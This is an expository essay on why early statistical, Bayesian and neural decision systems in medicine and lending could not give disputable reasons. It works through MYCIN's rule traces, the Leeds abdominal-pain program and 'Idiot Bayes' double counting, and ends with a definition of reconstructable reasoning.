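# Why early machine-learning systems could not give their reasons, and why opaque neural outputs fail audit

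## Early statistical and neural systems

In machine learning, past examples determine how a computer program treats a new case more than a programmer's written instructions do. Medicine and consumer lending adopted its statistical forerunners early because both fields keep large files of cases whose outcomes eventually become known, such as the defect a surgeon sees or whether a borrower repays. From about 1960, programs calculated the probability of a disease from a patient's findings and the odds of default from an applicant's answers. Doctors and lenders could act on these numbers, but they had difficulty explaining why a result was 0.8 and not 0.3 in terms the patient or applicant could check and dispute. Neural networks, which spread after 1986, made this harder. Auditors, who independently examine the evidence to decide whether a system or a decision meets stated criteria, face the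 same difficulty.

### Fitting a model to past cases

A model in this sense is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes facts about a case, such as age, blood pressure or years in a job, and produces a score or a probability. Each weight sets how strongly one quantity affects another. Training, which statisticians call fitting, means choosing the weights that bring the outputs as close as possible to what happened in past cases. Analysts usually hold back some of the past cases and test the finished model on them, because a formula with enough weights can match its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones.

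This reasoning predates computers. Durand (1941), in *How Risks Can Be Studied*, applied it to borrowers' years in their occupation, using 100 good loans and 100 bad ones from a New England bank. The average was 10.76 years for good borrowers and 7.16 for bad ones. People with less than three years made up 30.0% of the bad loans and 22.2% of the good, a ratio of about 1.4. If the bank knows that 2% of all its loans go bad, its estimate for these short-tenure borrowers is 2% times 1.4, or 2.8%.

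The 2.8% rate means that about 28 of every thousand such borrowers will turn out to be bad risks, but it can't be used to tell which ones. The rate also depends on whose files were used to calculate it. Durand warned that because the bank had already turned away the applicants it distrusted, a fact that loan officers screened for strictly could look almost useless in the data even if it mattered a great deal.

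Modern credit scores follow the same design with far larger files. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes a sample of 301,536 people's credit records as they stood in June 2003 and again in December 2004. The earlier records supplied the facts and the later ones supplied the outcomes. Someone also has to decide what counts as an outcome. Two commercial scores in the report both estimate the probability of "default" in a loose sense, but for different events. One estimates the chance that at least one of a person's existing accounts will become seriously delinquent, and the other estimates the chance for one account picked at random. The Federal Reserve, too, checked scores against results by group, and found that over any range of scores, people with higher scores defaulted less often.

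### Bayesian diagnosis programs

Warner, Toronto and colleagues in Salt Lake City applied this kind of reasoning to congenital heart disease in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961). Their table set 33 diagnoses, one of them "normal", against 50 findings such as age group, heart murmurs, electrocardiogram readings and cyanosis (a blue tinge from lack of oxygen). Each entry is the percentage of patients with a diagnosis who have a given finding. For example, the entry for severe cyanosis under one form of tricuspid atresia, in which a heart valve is missing, is 65. The figures came from published reports, the records of 1,035 patients and, for rare defects, the group's own estimates.

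A computer then combined the frequencies by Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem for working back from effects to their probable causes:

P(disease | findings) = P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × … ÷ S

The vertical bar means "given". P(disease) is the share of patients who have the disease, regardless of their findings, and each further term is a frequency from the table. For a finding the patient lacks, the program uses one minus the frequency. S is the sum of the same product over all diagnoses, so that the probabilities add to one.

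Warner's group gave an example with two diseases and three findings. The first disease accounts for 23% of patients and the second for 77%, and the patient has findings one and three but not two. For the first disease, the product is 0.23 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) × 0.6, or about 0.004. For the second, it is 0.77 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.5, or about 0.246. The second disease therefore gets about 98% of the total.

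Multiplying in this way is sound only if the findings occur independently of one another within each disease. The group therefore did not list clubbed fingers as a separate finding, because they appear in the same patients as severe cyanosis and the program would have counted the same evidence twice. The program printed a list of every disease with a probability above 1%. In one test case it gave a probability of 0.83 to isolated pulmonary stenosis, a narrowing on the way from the heart to the lungs, and surgery later confirmed the diagnosis. The probability would have been 0.97 if the patient had not complained of breathlessness when lying down.

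Toronto, Veasy and Warner, in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1963), compared the program with three physicians over 202 observations of 74 patients. The program listed the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases and the physicians in 88%. This test was lenient, since a diagnosis given a probability of only 1% counted as listed. But the average probability given to the correct diagnosis was also similar, at 62% for the program and 61% for the physicians. The program's results depended heavily on who had examined the patient. It gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 73% when it used an experienced heart specialist's findings and 50% when it used a third-year resident's.

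The disease rates in the table held only for patients referred to that one laboratory, and even there they proved unstable. The table listed normal hearts as 10% of referrals, but they made up nearly 32% of the cases in the 1963 series. A printed probability of 0.83 therefore applied to patients with the same findings in a population with the table's rates, and another clinic would have needed its own table.

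### Scorecards and written rules

Lenders developed the same kind of number from a different starting point. Before scoring, credit managers at banks and department stores judged applicants largely by impression. According to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022), they tried to infer whether a person was organised and mature, and could refuse someone on suspicion of drinking, or because of race, sex or marital status. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in 1956 and by 1958 had installed a scoring table at a finance company in Missouri. Their analysts retrieved closed accounts from storage, compared borrowers who had repaid with those who had not, and printed the result as a scorecard. A clerk looked up the points for each answer and added them by hand. Clerks could reliably add the points for only about ten to twelve questions.

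The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred American lenders from refusing credit on grounds such as race, sex, marital status or religion. Each scorecard was specific to one lender's customers until 1989, when Fair and Isaac's firm, now FICO, released a general score that any lender could buy. In 1995 the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decided to require such a score for every mortgage application.

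Other researchers tried to use an expert's knowledge instead of statistics of past cases, writing it by hand as rules of the form "if these findings hold, conclude this". The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on treating serious infections. Getting every rule from a specialist and writing it down was slow. Dybowski and Gant (2001), in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, name this "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" as the reason applied artificial intelligence turned during the 1980s to methods that extract what they need from data.

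### Neural networks after 1986

Artificial neural networks began as a crude imitation of nerve cells. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit that adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt developed this into the perceptron from 1958 and added a rule for setting its weights from examples. The rule worked for a single layer of weights, which can separate two kinds of case only by a flat boundary. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that the rule did not extend to several layers, and many researchers left the field. In the mid-1980s several of those who remained independently discovered back-propagation, which can train networks with several layers.

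With one layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output, the network that Dybowski and Gant describe comes down to one line, here in lighter notation:

y = g( v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ · f( w₀ⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · xᵢ ) )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inputs x₁, x₂, … are the facts about the case, and i numbers them. The weight wᵢⱼ sets how strongly input i affects hidden unit j. Σᵢ means adding up over all the inputs, and the constant w₀ⱼ raises or lowers the sum. The function f is an S-shaped curve that levels off when the sum is very high or very low. The result is the intermediate value held by hidden unit j. The second stage has the same form. The weight vⱼ sets how strongly hidden unit j affects the output, Σⱼ adds up over the hidden units, and v₀ is another constant. The function g then converts the total into a number y between 0 and 1, which the user can read as a probability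 if the network was trained suitably.

Without the hidden layer, the formula reduces to g(w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · xᵢ). With the usual choice of g and training method, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical technique in which each input has one weight. With ten inputs, it has 11 numbers to fit. Adding five hidden units raises the count to 61, and each input then affects the output through all five.

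Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out how to find all those numbers. Training starts from small random weights. For every case the procedure computes the output and compares it with the desired one, and the total error is

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is an actual output, d is the desired output, and the sum runs over all cases and all output units. Working backwards from the output layer, the procedure calculates how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower E, then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it. Then it does the whole thing again. One demonstration network, which had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, needed 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. At no point does anyone specify what a hidden unit should stand for. The task fixes only the inputs and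 the desired outputs, and the hidden units take whatever values help to reduce the error.

Jensen (1992), in *Using Neural Networks for Credit Scoring*, applied the standard procedure to lending, using a personal computer running DOS. The data covered 125 credit applicants whose loan outcomes were already known. The inputs were demographic and credit information, and three output units represented the possible outcomes: paid off, delinquent, or charged off as a loss. After training on part of the data, the network classified 76 to 80% of the held-out applicants correctly. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a few applicants can noticeably change the percentage in such a small sample, and always predicting "paid off" would also have done well if most borrowers had repaid. The experiment is better evidence that a desktop computer and a small file of old applications were now enough to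 build a scoring system.

Older methods remained competitive with neural networks. *Machine-learning algorithms for credit-card applications* (1992) reported that, on Bank of Scotland card applications, neural methods were about as accurate as programs that induce decision rules from examples, but took much longer to train. Medical researchers were still keen on networks. Dybowski (2000), in *Neural Computation in Medicine*, counted 2 articles on neural networks in Medline for 1990 and 473 for 1998. He cites a sleep study in which a network misclassified 10.6% of brain-wave recordings, against 18.3% for a simpler method that matches each recording to its nearest known neighbour. But he also cites StatLog, a European project that ran 24 methods on 22 data sets. A neural method came first on only one set, and traditional statistical methods came first on all three medical sets. The project's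 organisers were more favourable to networks, judging that they performed at or near the top almost every time when used carefully.

### Who asks for reasons

Doctors wanted more than accuracy from a computer consultant. The physicians Teach and Shortliffe surveyed for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) ranked the ability to explain its advice first among the things it should be able to do. A doctor seeing a patient may know things that were not entered into the program. To use that knowledge, she needs the steps that led to the answer for this patient, in medical terms, so that she can find the one she disagrees with. Dybowski and Gant describe such an explanation as a chain of inference whose steps mean something to the user, and distinguish it from general summaries of a model, such as a list of how each input affects the output.

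Dybowski and Gant were not sure that everyone needed an explanation of a neural network's outputs. People approve an ordinary predictive statistical model once extensive tests show that it is accurate enough, provided that someone keeps monitoring its performance. Dybowski and Gant asked why neural networks should face a stricter standard, and concluded that the need for an explanation depends on what the model is for.

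A refused loan applicant has less information than a doctor. She cannot see other borrowers' files, and in the early decades of credit scoring she could not see how many points each answer earned, because lenders were advised to keep the points private in case applicants tailored their answers. An explanation helps her if it identifies the facts in her record that counted against her. She can then correct any errors, or change what she can before she applies again.

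Bank examiners look at the model as well as at individual refusals. Bhide (2017) describes the guide for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank supervisor. Models built for one lender can raise fairness problems because they may include variables that the law prohibits or others correlated with them. Wealth and education, for instance, may improve predictions of default, but they are also likely to correlate with race, ethnicity, sex or age. An examiner can find a prohibited variable from a list of inputs, but to find a stand-in for one, the examiner has to know how the inputs relate to those characteristics and how they affect the scores of different groups. Under the guide, however, an examiner need not obtain any more information about the scoring system when the lender buys a generic score.

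## The difference between computation and reconstructable reasoning

A program can perform well without giving an expert any reasoning to correct. Anthony Gorry came to this view after his group at MIT built a program for acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which considers how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. The program made good decisions, but in 1973 Gorry wrote that a physician must also be able to see the steps in a deduction and the facts behind it, in medical terms, and correct any that are wrong. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the related work at Stanford, calls his essay a landmark.

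The Stanford group was then building MYCIN, a rule-based adviser on infections. At first, it had a command that displayed the rule MYCIN was trying. Over the next two years, Randall Davis developed this into TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let a doctor trace the whole chain of rules behind a question or conclusion. His chapter *Explanation* (1980) describes how TEIRESIAS worked and its limitations. The distinction between computation and reasoning that someone else can reconstruct follows largely from that description.

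### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

A blood or urine specimen may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but the laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify the bacteria. Doctors therefore often have to choose drugs before they know what they are treating. Davis explains in *Background* (1980) that MYCIN asked the doctor a series of questions, inferred which organisms were likely and recommended a treatment.

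One of MYCIN's rules applies when a patient has bacteria in the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site and the organism probably entered through the gut. The rule concludes that the organism is bacteroides, with a certainty factor of 0.7. Certainty factors run from −1 to 1 and express how strongly a rule's conditions, if they definitely hold, support its conclusion. They are not probabilities, and MYCIN combined them by its own conventions. For example, if a rule had several conditions, the least certain one set the certainty of the whole set. Evidence for and against a conclusion partly cancelled. In one consultation, a rule gave 0.8 for the conclusion that an organism could grow with or without oxygen, another gave 0.2 against it, and the combined value was 0.6.

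MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and tested each rule's conditions. Each condition became a smaller goal with its own rules. If the rules left the evidence for a goal between −0.2 and 0.2, MYCIN treated the answer as unknown and asked the doctor. For laboratory results, it asked the doctor first and used rules only if the doctor had no answer. The goals and the rules connecting them form a tree, with the treatment decision at the top and the doctor's answers at the bottom.

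### Replaying the steps

Davis assumed that replaying a program's actions can explain them if the replay is at the right level of detail. This made his task much easier, since TEIRESIAS only had to record what MYCIN did and display it, without simplifying or reinterpreting anything. He set three requirements for the level of detail and illustrated them with a chess program.

The record must be detailed enough for the reader to understand each operation. If a chess program reports only that it picked the best move, the reader learns nothing about how it picked. The record must also describe operations at a high enough level to be meaningful to the reader. A list of every data transfer inside the processor would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how the program chose its move. Finally, the record must be complete enough to account for everything the program did. Hidden side effects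 make this difficult, because a record that includes them all may fill up with irrelevant detail.

Davis built the explanation facility in four steps:

1. Choose the smallest operation that the system will explain. For MYCIN, this was the use of one rule.
2. Change the program so that it leaves a record whenever it performs that operation. MYCIN kept a history of the rules it tried, including those that failed.
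3. Choose a framework in which people can understand the record. Davis used the tree of goals.
4. Write a program that interprets the record within this framework and responds to the user's commands.

The third step limits which programs the method suits. Davis could not see what framework would let a physician who did not know the mathematics understand how a Bayesian diagnosis program worked. Finding a framework for MYCIN took little extra work, because specialists had written the rules in terms they used themselves and the program applied them in a fairly natural way.

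Davis ranked the accuracy of MYCIN's explanations above their readability. He admits that the group was tempted to make the less impressive parts of the program's behaviour look better, but says they resisted because experts would use the explanations to find mistakes.

### A consultation, rule by rule

Davis reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the laboratory obtained a significant number of the organism. The doctor types WHY, and TEIRESIAS displays rule 54. Under this rule, there is strong evidence (0.9) that the organism is causing disease that needs treatment if the method of collecting the specimen was sterile, the number of organisms was significant, and the culture site is not normally sterile. The display marks the sterile collection as already established.

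Typing WHY again moves one level up the tree, to rule 21. Under this rule, if the specimen is less than seven days old and the organism is causing significant disease, the culture site is definitely (1.0) a site of infection. A third WHY leads to rule 95. MYCIN has already established three of its conditions: the culture came from blood, the organism is gram-positive (it holds the dye in a standard laboratory stain), and it entered through the gut. If the abdomen or pelvis is also infected, there is strong evidence (0.9) that the treatment should cover Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut. The doctor can now see how a question about the number of bacteria in a sample bears on the choice of drugs.

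The HOW command goes down the tree instead. When the doctor applies it to the goal of deciding which organisms to cover, TEIRESIAS lists rule 95 as in use, rule 162 as already successful and rule 115 as still to come. A further HOW shows that, under rule 162, the treatment should definitely cover bacteroides because the culture came from blood, the organism entered through the gut and the patient's defences are weak. Rule 115 would add weak evidence (0.2) for a type of streptococcus if the patient had a brain abscess. Some branches end in the doctor's own answers. In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), the doctor asks how MYCIN knows the result of the stain, and MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

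A doctor reading this consultation might well doubt rule 95, because Enterobacteriaceae are gram-negative and one of the rule's conditions is a gram-positive stain. The rule may still be right, since an infection that starts in the gut can involve several kinds of bacteria, and the drugs may have to cover some that the culture has not shown. But the doctor knows which step to question and can tell what would change if she rejected it. She would lose this argument for covering Enterobacteriaceae but keep the one for covering bacteroides, which depends on rule 162.

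The same printout has a second problem. Rule 54 applies only if the culture site is not normally sterile. Rule 95 gives the site as blood, and another example in the chapter shows that MYCIN counted blood as normally sterile. If both rules refer to the same culture, rule 54 must fail whatever the doctor answers, so it was no reason to ask the question. This may just be a slip in an illustrative example, but a reader can find it from the printout alone.

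Davis also shows an expert using these commands to repair MYCIN, from which Davis had removed a rule to create a fault. MYCIN listed two possible organisms for a 34-year-old man with a blood infection, and the expert objected to one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The rule behind this suggestion applied only if the organism's general category was unknown. The expert typed HOW to find out why it was unknown, and TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have supplied the category but had failed. One required an infection caught in hospital, which this patient did not have. The other was for infants with meningitis. The expert decided that a rule was missing and began to add it as rule 383.

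### A definition

Together, Davis's demands and Gorry's requirement define reconstructable reasoning as a record of the steps behind one decision. Each step must be meaningful in the subject's own terms and open to dispute individually, and the steps together must be enough to produce the decision.

A step is meaningful if it makes a claim about the subject, such as infections or borrowers, that someone who knows the subject can understand. The steps are sufficient if a person can reach the same decision using only the steps and the facts of the case. They are open to dispute one by one if the person can reject a single step, keep the others and work out how this affects the decision. These conditions apply to the steps that actually led to the decision, not to a plausible explanation composed afterwards, however easy it is to follow.

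Davis's repair session depends on openness to dispute, although he does not list it among his demands. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation in such systems, Southwick (1991) judges an explanation by whether it lets the user act on the conclusion or refute it. He warns that an explanation can make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they need to refute it.

A program is reproducible if the same model gives the same output for the same input, and nearly any program of the period would be reproducible if someone kept the program and inputs unchanged. Reproducing an output shows that it was not a random fault or a later alteration, but it doesn't give a doctor any step of reasoning to question. Reconstructable reasoning also doesn't require reproducibility, since a physician's written opinion may set out every step clearly even though the same physician might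 reach another conclusion next month.

Davis argues that source code is also a poor explanation, because it contains too much detail about how the program carries out each operation and too little about what the programmer meant by it. The LISP operation CAR, for example, takes the first element of a list, but inside a loop the programmer usually means "the next one". Source code also covers every case the program might handle, whereas a person disputing a decision needs the steps the program took in their case.

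An MIT program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis explained its advice by translating its own code and the record of its operations into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) prints the result for a patient with myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency. According to the printout, the program added myxedema to one list of conditions, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to the reasons for reduction. Most of this is the computer's record-keeping, which a doctor doesn't need. The medical point, that the patient should get less of the drug, is only implied.

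Justification, the grounds for thinking a step is correct, is harder to separate from reasoning. In 1979, Swartout had medical students and junior doctors try the digitalis program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer himself, because the program had no access to the reason, which was that the patient was about to have surgery, and surgery can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The programmers had used such knowledge when they wrote the program, but it could work without it.

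A record can therefore be reconstructable without being justified. The doctor can see that upcoming surgery led to a smaller dose and can dispute that step from her own knowledge, even if the record does not explain why surgery calls for a smaller dose. Many people would still like the explanation. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of an expert system, and found that justification changed their attitudes to it more than other types of explanation did. This result is about acceptance, so it does not show that justification made the auditors better at finding the system's mistakes.

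### Three test cases

Long division is pure computation, but it also meets the definition of reconstructable reasoning. To divide 952 by 7, a pupil notes that 7 goes into 9 once with 2 left over, into 25 three times with 4 left over, and into 42 six times exactly, which gives 136. Each line is a claim about numbers, the lines together produce the answer, and a teacher who finds a wrong digit can point to the line with the mistake. The pupil may not know why the method works, so steps can be reconstructable without a justification.

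Computation and reasoning coincide when the subject is arithmetic. If a lender divides an applicant's debts by her income, the working proves that the lender got the ratio right, but it doesn't help the applicant dispute the lender's view that people with this ratio are bad risks. Davis similarly argues that a replay of the arithmetic behind a complex electrical circuit would teach very little physics, because the reader would have to work out what each number meant.

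A hypothetical table that lists every possible combination of findings, with the correct diagnosis beside each, shows that a system can be right without having reasons. With 50 yes-or-no findings, the table would need 2⁵⁰ rows, or about 1.1 quadrillion, so nobody could build it. Its diagnoses would be reproducible and always correct. But the record of each diagnosis would contain only one step, finding the row and reading the answer, so a doctor who disagreed could only reject the answer as a whole.

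The table could match a rule-based program on every possible patient. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in the information processing that produces it. If this is correct, nobody can tell from a system's answers alone whether reconstructable steps produced them. Even if the people who compiled the table reasoned carefully about every row, their reasoning would be in any notes they kept, not in the table.

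In the last case, a clerk with a calculator replaces the computer. She could apply a small neural network, with ten inputs and five hidden units, to a loan applicant by doing 55 multiplications, adding up the results and using the S-shaped curve where the formula requires it. She would probably finish within an hour and could keep every line of the working.

This record is enough to produce the decision, and anyone can check it. But if the third hidden unit comes to 0.62, the clerk can confirm that the sums give 0.62 and still be unable to tell the applicant what the number means about him. If he objects, they can dispute only the arithmetic. Davis's demand for a high enough level is the one the record fails. It makes no difference that a person has understood and carried out every operation, because she understood them only as arithmetic, which does not answer the applicant's question about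 his loan.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN was the best early example of reconstructable reasoning, but its own builders found gaps in it. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. He expected rules that experts had written, and that MYCIN could display in English, to make good teaching material. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains why they did not.

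Clancey's best-known example is a MYCIN rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but could not see why it was correct. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this. From the rule alone, a doctor cannot tell whether it guards against stained teeth or against death. Knowing the reason also helps her tell when to break the rule, for instance when the infection may kill the child and tetracycline would stop it.

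Clancey found that the specialists often couldn't say why the rules they believed and followed were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken but left out. The connection between tetracycline and teeth is the same for every child, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through it each time. Clancey's objection therefore applies to a good deal of expert human reasoning too. This is a reason not to make justification part of the definition, since few doctors' decisions would meet that standard.

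A justification also has no natural stopping point. Someone who learns that tetracycline settles in bone can ask how, and within a few steps the answer is about chemical bonds. Clancey thought that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand, which differs from person to person. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a prototype built on this principle. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. When a user at level 3 asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones, the program displayed two causal steps, then four when the user asked for more detail.

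Clancey once thought of a justification as an objective account of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he held that people can give any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change, and that the useful thing to record is what was wrong with the previous version. On this view, even a rule with its justification attached would remain open to argument.

Clancey's other objection was to MYCIN's strategy, the order in which it pursued its goals. A doctor often has a reason for asking about one possibility before another. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and each rule's number depended only on when someone had entered it. Clancey pointed out that MYCIN asked about drinking before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

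The order of conditions within a rule had a purpose that the rule did not show. The alcoholism rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition is there to avoid asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and is not evidence about the infection. Both conditions look the same in the printout, so the doctor has to guess which one is medical evidence.

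Davis had already conceded part of this in a footnote. Rule writers had ordered the conditions of some rules so that MYCIN would check certain facts first. Nothing in the system marked these rules, and Davis names such gaps as a frequent cause of cryptic explanations. Usually the hidden ordering affects only which questions appear and when, so the conclusion still follows from the displayed rules. But sometimes the order affects the result. Clancey describes a rule that determines whether an organism needs oxygen only if the other rules have failed to do so. MYCIN had to try this rule last, and someone who replayed the rules in a different order could get a different answer.

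The largest gap in MYCIN's explanations was in the choice of drugs. Rules covered some of it, but complex LISP code handled much of the search for a combination with few drugs, few side effects and wide coverage. TEIRESIAS could explain only rules, so it could not explain this code. A doctor could therefore follow the argument for covering bacteroides through several levels but could not get a comparable account of why MYCIN had picked one combination of drugs over another. The code was available to anyone on the project and was as reproducible as the rest of MYCIN.

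### Degrees of reconstructability

Most real systems therefore meet the definition to some degree, and the degree can change within a single decision. MYCIN came close to meeting it fully when identifying an organism. It did worse on the order of its questions, because a doctor could see which goal a question served but not why that goal came first. It failed to meet the definition where it used LISP code to choose between drugs.

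How much the gaps in a system's explanations matter depends on the kind of challenge. Southwick divides explanations into three types and illustrates them with a car that has broken down. A trace lists the steps: the engine spluttered, and a spluttering engine may have a faulty fuel filter. A strategic explanation gives the plan, which was to check the fuel system first because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. A deep explanation gives the cause, which is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. A mechanic who thinks the filter is fine needs only the trace to find the step she disagrees with. To judge whether the system overlooked something, she needs the strategy. If the car is unusual, she needs the cause to decide whether the rule applies. MYCIN could supply the trace, a little of the strategy and almost none of the causes.

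Even MYCIN's traces included certainty factors, which nobody could break down into reasons. A doctor might accept rule 95 but think its certainty factor of 0.9 is too high and prefer 0.5. The trace contains no steps behind the 0.9 for her to examine. Clancey found that in rules about causes, these numbers generally mixed two judgements, how likely an organism was and how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. Two specialists could therefore agree on every medical fact and still choose different numbers.

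How much of the reasoning can be reconstructed also depends on the reader. Davis said explicitly that he meant "comprehensible" and "complete" for people who work in the field. A patient reading the same printout could check the facts about himself, such as whether he had caught the infection in hospital. But to question rule 95 he would need to know that Enterobacteriaceae are gram-negative, which is not in the printout.

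## Why a statistical probability is not a reason

Davis doubted that a program using Bayes' rule could explain itself to a physician as MYCIN did, though he accepted that such programs might work well. He argued in *Explanation* that giving more or less detail would not help, because the calculation does not follow the steps physicians normally take, and its designers never meant it to.

Bayesian programs do not think as physicians do, but they could still give reasons. A reconstructable step has to make sense to a doctor, but she need not think that way herself. "This finding is three times as common in appendicitis as in other causes of abdominal pain" is a claim about patients that a surgeon can dispute. Whether a Bayesian program can supply reasons therefore depends on what it displays besides the final probability.

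### The Leeds abdominal-pain program

Bayesian diagnosis did well in a demanding test at the General Infirmary in Leeds. Over eleven months in 1971, Tim de Dombal and his colleagues compared human and computer-aided diagnosis in 304 patients with acute (sudden) abdominal pain. They published the study in 1972, and Hasman describes their work in a later commentary. All but eight patients had one of seven conditions, such as appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder or "non-specific" pain with no apparent cause. Surgeons often operated on these patients, so the correct diagnosis usually became known quickly.

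A registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, questioned and examined each patient. The researchers entered these first findings into the computer, which calculated a probability for each condition. They did not show the result to the surgeons, in case it influenced the treatment. They counted the most probable condition as the computer's diagnosis, which was correct for 279 patients (91.8%). The most senior clinician to see each patient was correct for 242 (79.6%), despite sometimes seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The computer's 25 failures include the eight patients whose conditions were not on its list and two whose findings the clinicians could not agree on.

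The program missed one of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, while the senior clinicians did so in 27. Surgeons operated on more than twenty patients and found nothing that needed surgery.

Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, reports that the Leeds system, using 55 findings, later halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery in 12 hospitals. He cites this against MYCIN's builders, who had written that the Bayesian approach becomes unworkable in realistic systems. But recording findings carefully on a standard form and getting regular feedback may have helped the surgeons as much as the computer's answers did. During the Leeds trial, which grew to 552 patients, the surgeons' own diagnoses improved markedly, and the share of appendices that burst before the operation fell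 from 36% to 4%. After the trial ended, the figures moved back towards their old levels.

De Dombal's group compared the program to a stethoscope. A doctor considers what she hears through it but can disregard it when the rest of the case suggests something else. In both cases the doctor makes the decision, but a heart murmur gives her a new finding, while the program's probability combines findings she already has. She counts the same evidence twice if she adds that probability to her own impression of the case, and if she disagrees with it, she cannot tell which finding the program weighted differently.

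### One probability worked through

Bayes' rule is easier to follow in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. For one disease against all the alternatives, the rule becomes

odds after the findings = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × …

Each LR, or likelihood ratio, is a finding's frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among patients without it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of disease, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

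Suppose that a quarter of the patients on a ward have appendicitis, so the starting odds for a new patient are 1 to 3. The patient has pain in the lower right abdomen (a likelihood ratio of 4), tenderness when the doctor presses there (3) and a good appetite (0.5). With these invented figures, a simple Bayesian program would multiply the starting odds by the three ratios: 1/3 × 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 2. The odds of appendicitis are now 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

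A surgeon might object that the pain and the tenderness are largely the same evidence. The ratio of 3 compares all patients who have appendicitis with all those who don't. But many patients with pain in that spot will be tender there whatever the cause. Among them, tenderness may be only 1.25 times as common in appendicitis as in other conditions. Together, the two findings then multiply the odds by 4 × 1.25 = 5, not 12. The odds become 1/3 × 5 × 0.5, or about 0.83, and the probability of appendicitis drops from 67% to 45%, although no fact about the patient has changed.

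The surgeon could not have found this assumption from the 67% figure. Starting odds of 2 to 1 with no informative findings would give the same figure, and so would starting odds of 1 to 3 with a single finding worth 6. Rerunning the program would give her 67% every time. Even a list of the three ratios might not help, because the 4 and the 3 could both be correct, and the mistake is in multiplying them.

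Statisticians knew about the problem well, and the method was nicknamed "Idiot Bayes". Card (1975), in *The Logical Analysis of Clinical Medicine, Part One*, a teaching film for doctors, concedes that users normally assume the findings are independent when they are not, but says the method has proved robust in practice. One likely reason is that double counting often exaggerates a probability without changing which disease comes first. At 45%, appendicitis would still top the list if the other 55% were spread over six conditions. De Dombal's figure of 91.8% depends only on which condition came first, so a program could score just as well while giving many patients probabilities that were much too high.

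### What the number leaves out

Before relying on the 67%, a doctor would need to know several things, including the independence assumption and the group of patients the figure describes. The starting odds, like the disease rates in Warner's table, hold only for one clinic's patients. If only one in ten of a family doctor's patients with abdominal pain has appendicitis, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same three findings give a probability of 40%. The likelihood ratios may also change, since the patients without appendicitis will have a different mix of conditions.

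Moving to a narrower group still requires someone to decide which characteristics count. The patient may also be 70 years old, or have had abdominal surgery before, and the rate of appendicitis may be different in each of these groups. The more characteristics the program uses, the fewer past cases it has to learn from. A program can instead show the doctor the comparison group. Programs that look up the past patients most similar to the new one appear to diagnose abdominal pain about as accurately as Idiot Bayes. The doctor can read the matching records, though she still has to accept the program's measure of similarity.

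The probability also does not identify any cause. Lacave and Díez make this point in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* about a more elaborate type of model, a diagram whose links connect quantities that depend on one another. Mathematically, a link represents only this dependence. Designers can build the network so that its links represent causes, but the calculation is the same either way.

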